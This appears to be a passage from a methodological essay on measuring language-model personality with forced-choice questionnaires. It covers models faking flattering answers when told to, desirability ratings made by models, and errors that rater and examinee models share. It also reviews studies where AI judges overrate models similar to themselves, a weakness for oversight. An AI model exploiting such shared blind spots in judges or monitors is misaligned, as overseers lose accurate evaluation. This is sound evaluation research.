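| 2 | 0.37 | 6 | 0.37 | 0.91 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 13 | 0.38 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 1.09 | 12 | 0.70 | 0.94 |
| Likert | – | – | 0.47 | – |

Versions 3 and 4 have almost the same number of mixed-keyed groups, but the rise was nearly twice as large in version 4, which is less closely matched. This is good evidence that matching matters. Version 4 was even easier to fake than the Likert questionnaire, perhaps because seeing a flattering statement beside an unflattering one makes the better answer obvious.

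Keying also seems to matter. Versions 1 and 2 are about equally well matched, yet the rise was larger in the version with more mixed-keyed groups. We would expect this if equally keyed statements hide a general improvement in self-description. The pattern isn't entirely regular, since versions 2 and 3 differ greatly in matching and keying but showed the same rise.

Version 1 resisted faking, but its scores agreed least with the Likert scores, and its correlations between traits hardly resembled those in the Likert version. Li and colleagues recommend a compromise in which up to 30 per cent of the groups are mixed-keyed.

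By human standards, the models' matching in Okada and colleagues' questionnaire may be about as loose as the matching in version 3, which people still faked somewhat less than Likert items. The precision estimate above implies that human ratings of the two statements in Okada and colleagues' pairs differ by about 1.0 points on average. The average gap between two statements in any group of three is two thirds of the largest gap, which on a nine-point scale gives about 0.5 points for version 2 and 1.1 for version 3. The comparison is rough because the traits, the answer formats and the source of the ratings all differ.

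Bäckström and Björklund are more sceptical and argue that forced choice carries the same information as Likert items, including desirability. They used real Likert answers from two personality questionnaires to simulate each person's forced choices. For each random group of three statements, the program chose the one the person had rated highest as the best description and the one rated lowest as the worst. With 1,000 groups that included both kinds of keying, the simulated scores on a conventional questionnaire correlated at 0.93 to 0.98 with the Likert scores.

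Traits in that questionnaire correlate with one another, which Bäckström and Björklund attribute partly to desirability. Most of this correlation remained in the simulated forced choices, where it averaged 0.24, compared with 0.34 in the Likert answers. The researchers argue that these correlations should have disappeared if forced choice removed the influence of desirability.

However, the simulation could not have shown a benefit from matching, because the program combined statements at random. It also derived every choice from a Likert answer, so any flattery in the answers passed into the choices. Nobody compared two statements directly or had an incentive to fake. The results show that forced choice gives no automatic protection, and version 4 in Li and colleagues' experiment supports this with real choices. The simulation does not contradict the finding that closer matching reduced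 faking.

Bäckström and Björklund agree that desirability needs to be controlled, but they would do it by rewriting the statements in neutral language, whatever the questionnaire's format. This would also ease the conflict between matching and keying. If a statement about being outgoing and one about being reserved are both neutral, a test builder can pair either with a neutral statement about another trait without making one answer look better. Okada and colleagues' pool had few neutral statements. Only two of their 30 pairs have ratings near the midpoint of 5, one of which is "Keep in the background" with "Do not like poetry".

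With a pool of neutral statements, the ratings could be less precise, because even two statements paired at random would look about equally desirable. But Bäckström and Björklund's earlier rewriting study showed that neutral statements about the same trait correlate less strongly with one another, so the questionnaire may need more of them. A test builder would also have to check separately how well models rate statements near the middle of the scale, because a correlation over the whole range doesn't show this.

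## What shared errors do to the results

When a language model takes Okada and colleagues' questionnaire, the effect of errors in the desirability ratings depends on whether that model misjudges the same statements in the same way as the raters.

The algebra below works out the consequences. It is an original derivation, not a published result, and it shows what shared errors would do without showing how large they are. In symbols, the earlier equation for a model's rating is

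R = H + S + e

where H is the human value, S the systematic error and e the noise. The examinee's answer depends on how desirable the item looks to the examinee:

P = H + λS + f

λ (lambda) is how much of the rater's systematic error the examinee shares. It is 1 if the examinee shares all of that error and 0 if it shares none. The last term, f, covers the examinee's other deviations from the human value.

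A model that takes a test it rated may not have a λ of exactly 1, because rating "an adult person" and answering about oneself are different tasks. λ may also differ between traits, but a single number is enough to show the main effects.

### Matched pairs

If two statements have the same R and the noise in R is negligible, any difference between them in S comes with an equal and opposite difference in H. The examinee then sees a gap of

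(λ − 1) × difference in S + difference in f

If the test builder matches the statements on human ratings instead, H is equal and the gap is

λ × difference in S + difference in f

For example, "Have a good word for everyone" and "Am not easily bothered by things" both average about 8.1 in the models' ratings and form one of the matched pairs. Suppose, using invented human ratings, that people would also rate the calm statement 8.1 but the kind one only 7.1. The models would then have overrated the kind statement by one point. If we ignore f, the values for an examinee with a λ of 0.8 are 7.9 for the kind statement and 8.1 for the calm one, which is nearly a match. For an examinee with a λ of 0.2, they are 7.3 and 8.1.

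Suppose the builder uses human ratings and pairs the kind statement with one that people and models both rate 7.1. People see no difference between the two, but for the examinee with a λ of 0.8, the kind statement is at 7.9 and the other is at 7.1.

| λ | Gap when matched on model ratings | Gap when matched on human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (same errors as the rater) | 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
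| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| 0 (same view as people) | 1.0 | 0 |

Matching on model ratings leaves a smaller gap than matching on human ratings whenever λ is above one half. Model ratings that are wrong about people can therefore suppress faking in a related model better than accurate human ratings would. A test builder who only wanted to stop GPT-5 from faking might prefer the model ratings.

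Shared errors become a problem when the builder compares examinees. Suppose each point of gap adds 1 to the constant c in the choice formula above, and neither examinee's traits favour either statement. If both try equally hard to look good, the examinee with a λ of 0.8 picks the calm statement 55 per cent of the time and the one with a λ of 0.2 picks it 69 per cent of the time. If the raters overrated kindness throughout, the second model's agreeableness score would drop more than the first's, and a researcher could mistake this for a difference in personality or in willingness to fake.

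Okada and colleagues report that resistance to faking varied between models, and they suggest that training and response policies interact with the format. Differences in λ could also explain the variation, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro took a test matched on their own ratings and the Claude models did not. Okada and colleagues also propose giving the same questionnaire to people. People have a λ of 0, so they would see the full error in every pair.

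The damage grows as the model's ratings move further from human ratings. The next table shows the typical gap in human ratings, in points on the nine-point scale, between two statements with identical model ratings. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier estimate of matching precision.

| Correlation between model and human ratings | Gap for people | Gap for λ = 0.8 | Gap for λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
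| 0.99 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.95 | 1.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| 0.80 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

When the ratings are very accurate, it hardly matters which model takes the test. Hommel's model reached a correlation of 0.80 in its first test. At that level of accuracy, an examinee less related to the rater could pick out the better-looking statement in many pairs.

### Estimating how far desirability drives answers

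A researcher can also use the ratings to measure socially desirable responding, by testing how closely an examinee's answers follow them, as Edwards did with people. Suppose that a model's answers rise by β for each point of desirability it perceives. If its errors are unrelated to the human values, a regression on human ratings recovers β. A regression on model ratings gives

β × (variance of H + λ × variance of S) / (variance of H + variance of S)

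When the ratings correlate at 0.95 with human ones, S makes up about 10 per cent of their variance. The regression recovers 98 per cent of β for an examinee with a λ of 0.8 and 92 per cent for one with a λ of 0.2. When the correlation is 0.80, it recovers 93 and 71 per cent respectively. A model related to the rater therefore looks more influenced by desirability than an unrelated one, even if desirability influences both equally.

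This bias is small at 0.95 because the statements range from very bad to very good, so human values account for most of the variation. Matching removes that variation and leaves mainly the errors, so the same ratings can be good enough for a regression but too crude for close pairing. The bias would be larger in a regression that included only flattering statements.

A researcher who wants to measure how far a model follows its own sense of what looks good needs ratings that reflect that sense, including its errors. Human ratings therefore aren't always the better choice, because they measure how far the model gives answers that people admire.

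### Predicting success from difficulty ratings

Let H be an item's difficulty for people and P its difficulty for the examinee. Suppose the rater's estimate is R = H + S, where S is the rater's error, and P = H + λS plus noise. P then differs from R by (λ − 1) × S plus noise. The sign of λ depends on why the rater went wrong.

If a rater places an item one unit too low on the Rasch scale, its rating predicts that 73 per cent of examinees whose ability equals the item's human difficulty will succeed, but only 50 per cent of people at that ability do. If the rater underestimated the item because it has knowledge that people often lack, a related model probably has that knowledge too. With a λ of 0.8, that model succeeds 69 per cent of the time. The rating therefore looks accurate when a researcher checks it on related models, but it would mislead a school that used it for students. This is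 a realistic concern because models' difficulty ratings agree more with one another than with students' results.

The rater may instead have overlooked a trap in the item. A related model may fall into the same trap, which makes the item harder for that model than for people. With a λ of −0.5, the model succeeds only 38 per cent of the time, compared with a predicted 73 per cent. In this case, the rating is least accurate for the models most closely related to the rater. Shared error can therefore make difficulty ratings look either better or worse than they are, depending on which kind of mistake is more common in the item pool.

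### Agreement offered as proof of validity

Agreement between raters doesn't show whether they are right or share the same error. In *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026), four models answered 3,000 yes-or-no questions about features of writing systems, and all four gave the same wrong answer on 172 of them. A researcher who treated unanimity as proof would have accepted all 172 wrong answers.

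Okada and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate for desirability. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each correlated at 0.95 with human ratings. If their departures from the human ratings had nothing in common, their ratings would correlate with each other at 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.90. The actual correlation was 0.993. The partial correlation, which measures how closely two sets of ratings agree once the human ratings are held constant, is then

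(0.993 − 0.95²) / (1 − 0.95²) = 0.93

This suggests that the two models' ratings differ from people's in almost the same way. The estimate is rough because it combines a correlation for personality statements with correlations for adjectives. The prompt was also worded differently from the human survey, which may explain some of the shared difference.

### How often models make the same mistakes

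In the largest study of shared errors, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models' multiple-choice answers on two public leaderboards, one with 349 models and the other with 71. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the smaller leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent for random choice among the wrong options. On the larger one, they did so 42 per cent of the time, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

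Random choice is a low standard for judging agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong options would tempt anybody. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sets a stricter one. For each pair of models, it uses all the other models to estimate how often two wrong answers to a given question coincide, and counts only the agreement beyond that. This standard is better for finding pairs that are unusually alike, but it can't detect errors common to all models, because the baseline already includes them.

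Kim and colleagues also found that models from the same company or with the same architecture made more similar mistakes. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a company raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models agreed more on their wrong answers even when they shared neither. Faulty questions could explain part of this, since a strong model's few remaining "errors" may include correct answers that the scoring key marks as wrong.

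In another part of the study, which is closer to item rating, twenty models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions for 1,800 combinations. The researchers rated 450 of these themselves, subtracted the human rating from each model's rating, and correlated the differences. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation was about 0.65. Having the same developer added only 0.02, which could be due to chance.

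This is the most relevant figure so far, because the models were rating texts on a scale instead of answering questions. However, it probably overstates the error the models share. Both models are compared with the same human rating, so if the human rater was too harsh on one résumé, both models appear too generous. If noise in the human ratings made up half the variance of each model's differences from those ratings, the two models' differences would correlate at 0.5 even if the models shared no error.

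The same problem is more serious in forecasting. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events whose outcomes were already known. The error was the forecast minus the outcome, coded as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The models' errors correlated at 0.77 on average, and at 0.78 after excluding questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

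Spiro concludes that the three models function as "a single oracle with noise", but the correlation between their errors doesn't establish this. Suppose two forecasters ignore the questions and each write down random probabilities around 0.4, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If 40 per cent of the events happen, their errors correlate at 0.96, because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcomes are the same for both. A better sign of common error in Spiro's data is that all three models overestimated the chance of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

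Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) largely avoid this problem in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*. They gave 15 open models 529 Fermi questions, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as the number of piano tuners in a city. Each model answered each question about 350 times, so the researchers could separate the average error on a question from the variation between repeated answers, much as the model above separates S from e.

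For the typical model, the average errors made up 91 per cent of the error variance, so combining 30 answers from one model reduced its error by only 1.7 per cent. The models also made similar errors on the same questions, and all of them overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones. Fortuna and Bertalanič removed this trend, which also removed most of the correlation that comes from subtracting the same true value from each model's answer. The errors of different models still correlated at 0.60 to 0.69, and mistakes in the answer key explained little of this remaining correlation.

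Three rounds of debate between copies of a model reduced the spread of their answers by 93 per cent but left the error on each question almost unchanged. Teams of five different models with similar accuracy had 6.6 per cent less error than teams made up of copies of one model, though no combination beat the best single model. Unlike Kim and colleagues, the researchers found no clear sign that models from the same family had more similar errors. The largest model tested had 72 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for models like GPT-5.

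Models can also make the same errors because they all answer a different question from the one the researcher meant. In *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and two Gemini 3 models made 34 numerical estimates for use in regressions, and their errors correlated at 0.96 to 0.99. Part of this correlation came from a shared confusion between a variable's overall association with the outcome and its effect when the other variables stay constant. Correcting for the confusion lowered the correlations on real data, but not on a randomised test. Models rating desirability could make a similar mistake if they all took "an adult person" to mean an American office worker.

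### When models mark related models

Other evidence comes from models used as judges, which mark or compare other models' answers. A judge without an answer key relies on its own knowledge, so if it shares the examinee's error, it marks the wrong answer as right. Kim and colleagues found this when they used one model's answers as the key for grading others. The judge overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from its own developer. It underestimated stronger models, sometimes marking their correct answers wrong.

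Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured the effect with nine judges and 39 examinees. Each examinee answered thousands of difficult questions twice, once by choosing from options and once in its own words. From the multiple-choice answers, the researchers calculated how similar each examinee was to each judge:

similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

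The expected agreement is how often two unrelated models of the same accuracy would agree, so models that agree no more often than that have a similarity of zero. The judges then marked the free-text answers right or wrong without an answer key.

Goel and colleagues found that judges marked more of an examinee's answers as correct when the examinee was more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Much of this correlation was due to accuracy, since better models deserved better marks and also resembled the judges more. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlations ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and remained significant for all nine judges.

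In one case, Qwen2.5 72B, acting as judge, reversed the ranking of two models. It marked 71 per cent of Qwen2.5 7B's answers as correct and 67 per cent of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Qwen2.5 7B had scored 41 per cent on the multiple-choice version and Llama 3.1 70B had scored 51 per cent.

Only some judges favour their own model family. *Play Favorites* (2025) estimates this bias statistically and finds it in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral ones. Llama 3 8B marked its own answers down.

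Vera Pichardo (2026), in *Measuring Self-Rating Bias in LLM-Generated Survey Data*, tested whether a model rates its own survey answers differently than other raters do. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote 345 answers in words, each meant to express a particular rating from 1 to 5. Claude then rated the answers, as did GPT-4o and a program that compared each answer with sample statements. The error variance was 0.21 for Claude, 0.23 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the program.

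Vera Pichardo warns that the low variance makes models' ratings look more precise than they are. A simpler explanation for the low variance is that the models were more accurate. They recovered the intended rating 73 and 75 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the program.

The agreement between the two models is more relevant. They gave the same rating 86 per cent of the time, but would have done so at most 62 per cent of the time if their errors had been independent. Some of the shared errors may come from the texts, because if Claude wrote a lukewarm answer when it should have written an enthusiastic one, both raters were right to mark it lower. Replacing Claude with a rater from another developer only shrank the average error from −0.23 to −0.15, so self-rating had at most a small effect.

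### Three possible causes

Models may share errors because they learned from the same text, because one learned from another's output, or because their developers trained them towards similar preferences. The cause matters for choosing a rater. If the errors come from common text, nearly every model will share them, and a rater from another company won't help much. If they come from one model's output, only that model and those that learned from it will share them.

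In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) isolated the effect of learning from another model's output. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, then fine-tuned a separate copy of a smaller "student" model on each set of answers. The three larger models then judged the students by comparing their answers to new questions.

The leakage score measures how much higher a student's win rate is with its own teacher as judge than its average win rate under the two teachers. If a student wins 60 per cent of comparisons under its own teacher and 40 per cent under the other, its average is 50 per cent. Its score is 20 per cent, because 60 is 20 per cent higher than 50. With Mistral 7B as the student and GPT-4o and Gemini as the teachers, Li and colleagues found an average score of 23.6 per cent. They then varied how closely the judge was related to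 the model that wrote the training answers.

| Relation between the writer of the training answers and the judge | Leakage score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers, same prompts again | 19.3% |
| Writer had learned from the judge's answers, new prompts | 22.3% |
| Same family and similar generation | 8.9% |
| Same family, older generation | 2.8% |

Direct descent therefore mattered much more than family membership. But two judges with a low score may still share preferences, because the measure only detects preferences on which the judges differ. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 scored −0.1 per cent, and they would also score near zero if they preferred the same answers for the same reasons.

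Much of the leakage seems to come from writing style. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the leakage score for one pair of judges fell from 17.5 to 9.0 per cent. An examinee that answers a questionnaire with numbers has no style for a judge to recognise, so this part of the leakage should not affect item ratings. Leakage was weakest for mathematics and stronger for subjective questions. Desirability is a subjective judgement, so leakage may affect its ratings too, although this result comes from judging complete answers rather than items.

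In another experiment, the student learned from the teacher's preferences instead of its writing. The teacher chose the better of two answers, and the student learned to favour the kind of answer the teacher chose. A model might pick up another model's ideas of what looks good in a similar way. The score for these students was 5.2 per cent, compared with 23.6 per cent for students that copied the teacher's answers.

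The best evidence on the effect of shared text comes from an experiment on cognitive biases, such as choosing differently when the same option is described as a gain or a loss. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) fine-tuned two models pretrained on different text, each on its own instruction data and on the other's. They repeated the training with different random seeds and measured 32 biases. Models with the same pretraining had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data.

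The results from Itzhak and colleagues support the idea that systematic errors often originate in pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text. However, the models that resembled each other had started as the same pretrained model, a much closer link than the overlap in web text between GPT-5 and Gemini. The study also used fairly small models and did not examine desirability.

Similar preference training is the least tested cause. It could plausibly lead models from several companies to overrate kindness or calmness in the same way. Spiro lists it as a possible reason for the similar forecasts, along with shared training data and similar architecture, but does not separate their effects.

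### Studies that vary who writes the test

Most of this research concerns answers, estimates and forecasts. Even the résumé ratings were never used to build a test for other models. No published study appears to have had different models rate the same items, built a test from each set of ratings, and compared the scores of examinees related and unrelated to the rater. λ for desirability is therefore unknown.

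The closest studies vary which model writes the items. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had models write translation tests and mark the results. Each model ranked first on its own benchmark. The advantage came partly from the test texts and partly from the marking, and it was larger when the same model did both. Xu and colleagues attribute the advantage from the texts to each model's writing style, which made its texts uniform and easier for it to translate well.

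*Silencer* (2025) also finds that models tend to do better on benchmarks they generate, and treats the questions and the answer labels as separate sources of bias. But *From Static Benchmarks to Dynamic Protocol* (2026) reports no consistent advantage for the family that generated a set of reasoning problems. GPT models scored 0.5 points below the others on GPT's problems, Gemini models scored 0.2 below on Gemini's, and Claude models scored 2.0 above on Claude's. This comparison doesn't adjust for ability, so a weak family could benefit from its own problems and still score below the rest.

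These results show that a model can gain an advantage on a test it helped make, at least for some tasks. They don't apply directly to ratings, because a model that writes a test controls the wording and content of every item, while one that rates existing statements only affects which ones enter the test and which appear together. The advantage for models related to the rater could therefore be much smaller.

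## Testing whether rater and examinee share errors

A test builder can estimate λ for a particular rater, examinee and pool of items. The easiest check needs only more ratings, and the builder can run it before giving anyone the test. The later checks need answers from examinees, and one also needs a second version of the questionnaire.

### Have the examinees rate the items

The builder gives each examinee the rater's task and has a panel of people rate the same items under the same instructions. Every item then has three average ratings, from which the builder can calculate the partial correlation used earlier. Its general form is

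partial correlation = (r_RE − r_RH × r_EH) / √((1 − r_RH²) × (1 − r_EH²))

Here r_RE is the correlation between rater and examinee, and r_RH and r_EH are their correlations with the human ratings. A result of zero means the rater's departures from the human ratings don't help predict the examinee's. A result near 1 means both depart from the human ratings on the same items and in the same direction.

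GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, were each both rater and examinee. Their correlations of 0.993 with each other and 0.950 with people give the partial correlation of 0.93 calculated earlier. The rank correlations that Okada and colleagues report give a partial correlation of 0.88, so the result doesn't depend much on the models stretching or compressing parts of the scale.

The main weakness is that the formula assumes all three correlations come from the same items, but here only the two between a model and people come from adjectives. If the two models' ratings of the adjectives correlated at 0.97, the partial correlation would be 0.69. At 0.95 it would be 0.49, and at 0.90 about zero. Okada and colleagues could calculate the correct partial correlation without new data, since both models rated the same 100 adjectives.

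Noise in the human averages can also look like shared error. Suppose two models each correlate at 0.95 with the true human values and make completely unrelated errors. If the human averages have a reliability of only 0.80, the formula gives a partial correlation of 0.65, because both models appear to depart from people wherever the panel happened to be off. The builder can correct for this using the reliability of the human averages, ρ:

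corrected partial correlation = (ρ × r_RE − r_RH × r_EH) / √((ρ − r_RH²) × (ρ − r_EH²))

The correction brings the result back to zero in the example with unrelated errors. For GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it gives the following values.

| Reliability of the human averages | Corrected partial correlation |
|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.93 |
| 0.995 | 0.92 |
| 0.98 | 0.91 |
| 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 0.92 | 0.63 |
| 0.909 | 0 |

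Okada and colleagues don't give a reliability for the adjective norms. But 200 people rated each adjective, and an average of 200 ratings would have a reliability as low as 0.909 only if two judges' ratings correlated at less than 0.05. In Leistner and colleagues' German study, that correlation was about 0.76 for desirability. Noise is therefore a poor explanation here, though it could easily mislead a builder whose panel has a dozen people.

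Noise in the models' ratings makes shared error harder to detect. If GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated each item once instead of many times, the expected partial correlation would have dropped from 0.93 to about 0.75. Examinees should therefore rate the items as often as the rater does.

Differences in instructions are harder to correct afterwards. If individuals care less about some trait than society does, two models asked for their own view would appear to share an error when compared with people who judged society's view. Giving the models and the people the same wording avoids this problem. Britz and colleagues' participants rated how positive each adjective was for them personally, which allows a partial check. If controlling for both sets of human ratings substantially lowered the partial correlation, the wording would explain part of it.

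The two models may also agree because both are familiar with published questionnaires. In an example from Han and colleagues, GPT-4o identified an item as part of a ten-item version of the Big Five Inventory and named extraversion as its trait. Two models with this knowledge might rate an item mostly by the reputation of its trait rather than by its wording. The builder can repeat the test on newly written items, where agreement due to familiarity should be weaker.

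The estimate is also less precise with fewer items. With 100 items, a partial correlation of 0.3 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 0.11 to 0.47. With 30 items, the interval runs from −0.07 to 0.60, which is consistent with anything from no sharing of errors to a great deal of it.

When the rater and examinee depart from people by similar amounts, the partial correlation is also a rough estimate of λ for the rating task. A value of 0.93 would be far above 0.5, the threshold above which matching on model ratings leaves a smaller gap than matching on human ratings. However, the partial correlation doesn't measure how large the errors are. Two models that each correlated at 0.999 with people could have the same partial correlation, yet their errors would be too small to matter. The partial correlation also doesn't show that an examinee relies on the same judgements when it answers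 a questionnaire as when it rates items.

Goel and colleagues used the same statistic for models that mark answers, and measured similarity on one set of answers and favouritism on another. A builder can do the same by estimating λ from one half of the statements and checking its consequences in pairs made from the other half. If both steps used the same statements, a chance coincidence in the ratings could affect both.

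### Compare related and unrelated examinees

If the raters' errors make it harder for related examinees to tell which statement looks better, those examinees should fake less successfully than unrelated ones. Testing this requires both kinds of examinee to answer forced-choice items under honest and faking instructions.

In Okada and colleagues' experiment, six of the nine examinees came from the raters' model families, and the three Claude models (Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5) did not. All nine shifted much less in forced choice, so most of the improvement doesn't require a rater from the examinee's own family.

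It is still unknown whether the improvement is greater for models related to the raters. Okada and colleagues report that the trade-off between resisting faking and recovering the personas varied by model family, but they don't compare the six related models with the three Claude models. They also found no consistent effect of model size. Some smaller models hardly shifted in the forced-choice format, while some larger ones still shifted noticeably in both formats.

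The comparison should use the shift that remains in forced choice, because the reduction from Likert to forced choice can mislead. Okada and colleagues found the greatest reductions in the models that had faked most on Likert items. In an invented example, one model's effect falls from 3.0 to 0.3 and another's from 1.5 to 0.3. The reductions are 2.7 and 1.2, yet both models resist faking equally well in the finished questionnaire. If the first were a Gemini model and the second a Claude model, the reductions would suggest an advantage for models related to the raters, even though the difference had nothing to do with the ratings.

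Even a large difference would prove little, because the nine models come from only three families. Models from one developer share much of their training, and Claude models may differ from the others in how willingly they follow an instruction to fake. The fair comparison is therefore between families, and the Claude family would show the largest shift a third of the time by chance. If the nine models were independent, a result in which the Claude models shifted most could be significant, because there would be 84 ways to choose the three unrelated to the raters.

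Rotating the raters gives a much stronger test. A builder could make one questionnaire from the ratings of each of four model families, then give all four questionnaires to models from every family. The builder could then check whether examinees fake less on their own family's questionnaire than their general willingness to fake and the questionnaire's general quality would predict. The four sets of ratings can be matched one-to-one with the four families in 24 ways, so if relatedness made no difference, the true matching would show the largest advantage only about 4 per cent of the time.

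Finding no difference between families wouldn't rule out shared error, because all the families may share it. GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's ratings of a statement typically differed by about a third of a point, while either model's ratings differed from people's by roughly 0.9 points, as estimated. If Claude's ratings are just as close to theirs, the Claude models aren't an independent comparison, even though they come from a different family. Having Claude Opus 4.5 rate the statements 30 times would take 120 requests and would show whether a family comparison is worth running.

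Family is a crude measure of relatedness. Goel and colleagues found that judges favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own, even when those models came from other developers. With enough examinees, the builder could replace the family label with each examinee's partial correlation with the rater and test whether examinees with higher correlations fake less.

### Rebuild some of the pairs

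A more direct approach is to change the ratings and keep the same examinees. The builder collects ratings of the same pool of statements from humans or another model family, then forms new pairs under the same conditions. Every examinee takes both versions of the test with the same personas and the same two instructions.

If shared error affects faking, examinees with a high λ should fake less on the version matched on the original model ratings, and those with a low λ should fake less on the version matched on human ratings. This crossover is hard to explain otherwise. A better-built version should reduce faking in all examinees, and examinees who are more willing to fake should fake more on both versions.

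The pairs in Okada and colleagues' questionnaire offer a convenient place to begin. These six statements, now in three pairs, all have model ratings between 8.05 and 8.08:

- "Have a good word for everyone" and "Am not easily bothered by things"
- "Get chores done right away" and "Make friends easily"
- "Seldom get mad" and "Carry the conversation to a higher level"

The two statements about staying calm shouldn't be paired, because both measure neuroticism. Any other way of pairing the statements would match them almost equally well on the models' ratings, but the match on human ratings may vary considerably. The builder could therefore make one version in which the human ratings within pairs are as close as possible and another in which they are as far apart as possible, with almost perfect matches on the models' ratings in both. Both versions would use the same statements, so the statements'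 content couldn't explain a change in faking.

An examinee with a λ near 1 should fake about equally on the two versions, because its own ratings would show no gap in either, while one with a λ near zero should fake more where the human gaps are wide. Six statements are too few for a reliable result, but the builder can repeat the comparison in other parts of the scale where several statements have nearly equal model ratings.

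Pairing the statements differently always changes scores somewhat, even if the ratings are perfect. The builder therefore needs a second questionnaire that uses the original model ratings but different pairs. A change in scores can count as evidence about the ratings only if it is larger than the change between these two questionnaires.

Some pairs should stay the same in both versions of the questionnaire so that the builder can put the scores on one scale. It is also worth comparing the answers themselves, because the trait scores may not change even when most examinees' answers do. Okada and colleagues' scoring model gives each pair its own thresholds, which are the same for all examinees and both instructions. If a statement gains the same advantage with everyone, the thresholds account for it, and the trait scores may stay the same.

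If scores change more for some examinees than for others, or the examinees' order changes, comparisons between models depend on who rated the items. Suppose GPT-5 scores above Claude Opus 4.5 on agreeableness in one version of the test and below it in the other. Researchers shouldn't report either order as a fact about the models until they have used human ratings to find which item pairs are badly matched.

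If nothing changes, the errors may be small, or all the examinees may share them equally. The questionnaire may also be insensitive to matching, for instance if equally keyed pairs hide a general improvement in how examinees describe themselves. A third version can test for this by including some pairs whose items differ in desirability by two or three points, according to both people and models. If examinees' answers still don't shift when they are told to fake, the questionnaire can't detect the effect of smaller errors either.

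### Measure desirability from the answers

An examinee that tries to look good reveals what it considers desirable. When it is told to make a good impression instead of answering honestly, it should agree more with flattering Likert statements and less with unflattering ones. The size of this shift measures desirability without asking the examinee to rate it.

Okada and colleagues already have the data, with 50 honest and 50 faked Likert answers per statement for each model. With human ratings of the 60 statements on the same nine-point scale as the models' ratings, a researcher could estimate λ from the shifts. In the notation used earlier, with R for the rater's rating and H for the human one, the model of shared error implies

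shift = constant + β × H + βλ × (R − H) + noise

Regressing the shifts on H and R − H gives two coefficients, and λ is the second divided by the first. For example, coefficients of 0.40 and 0.30 would give a λ of 0.75. The researcher could estimate λ separately for each of the nine examinees and check whether it is higher for the raters and models related to them than for the Claude models.

The estimate would be imprecise with only 60 statements. Human ratings probably vary about three times as much across the statements as the raters' errors do, so the second coefficient's margin of error would be about three times the first's. Noise in the human ratings would also push λ towards 1, which again would make the errors look more widely shared than they are.

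Raw shifts understate the desirability of statements that examinees endorse even when answering honestly. Suppose the average answer to "Respect others" rises from 5.8 to 6.8 on the seven-point scale, while the answer to "Make friends easily" rises from 4.0 to 6.4. The second shift is more than twice as large, but both cover about four fifths of the distance to the top of the scale. Dividing each shift by the distance available is fairer, though the result becomes unstable when the honest answers are already close to 7.

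A model's answers may be flattering even when it is told to be honest. In *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Psychology*, Song, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared models' profiles on established questionnaires with those based on their responses to real users' queries. The profiles differed substantially, and the researchers concluded that the questionnaire answers reflect desired behaviour instead of stable psychological traits. If the honest answers are already flattering, the shift measures only the additional flattery. Okada and colleagues' personas probably reduce this problem, because playing a disorganised person calls for unflattering answers.

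A researcher can also skip the instruction to fake and, like Salecha and colleagues and O'Malley, compare answers to isolated questions with answers to a full questionnaire. O'Malley found that smaller models shifted more on the mental health questionnaires, while larger reasoning models shifted more on the lifestyle questionnaires. Models may therefore differ in which answers they improve and by how much, and averaging over all items would hide which answers they improve.

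An examinee's shifts can follow the ratings even if it ignores the desirability of individual statements. It might recognise which statements count towards extraversion and raise its answers to all of them equally. Researchers can test for this by comparing statements about the same trait that are keyed in the same direction. "Am the life of the party" and "Make friends easily" both indicate extraversion, but the models rated their desirability 6.47 and 8.07. If an examinee covers the same proportion of the available distance on both, and on other such sets of statements, it is improving its score on the trait regardless of how desirable each statement looks.

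### Agreement between models is not independent confirmation

The commonest mistake in reading any of these results is to treat models that agree as independent witnesses. When *n* raters make equally large errors that all correlate at *r*, their average is only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

raters with unrelated errors. If the partial correlation of 0.93 is about right, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro together are worth 1.04 independent raters. Ten such models would be worth 1.07, and no number of them would reach 1.08. Averaging them all would reduce the typical error by less than 4 per cent. Even with a correlation of 0.65, as Kim and colleagues found for résumé ratings, ten models would be worth about one and a half.

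The same caution applies when an examinee's behaviour matches the ratings. If GPT-5 mini's shifts closely follow GPT-5's desirability ratings, the two models have similar standards for what looks good, which people may or may not share.

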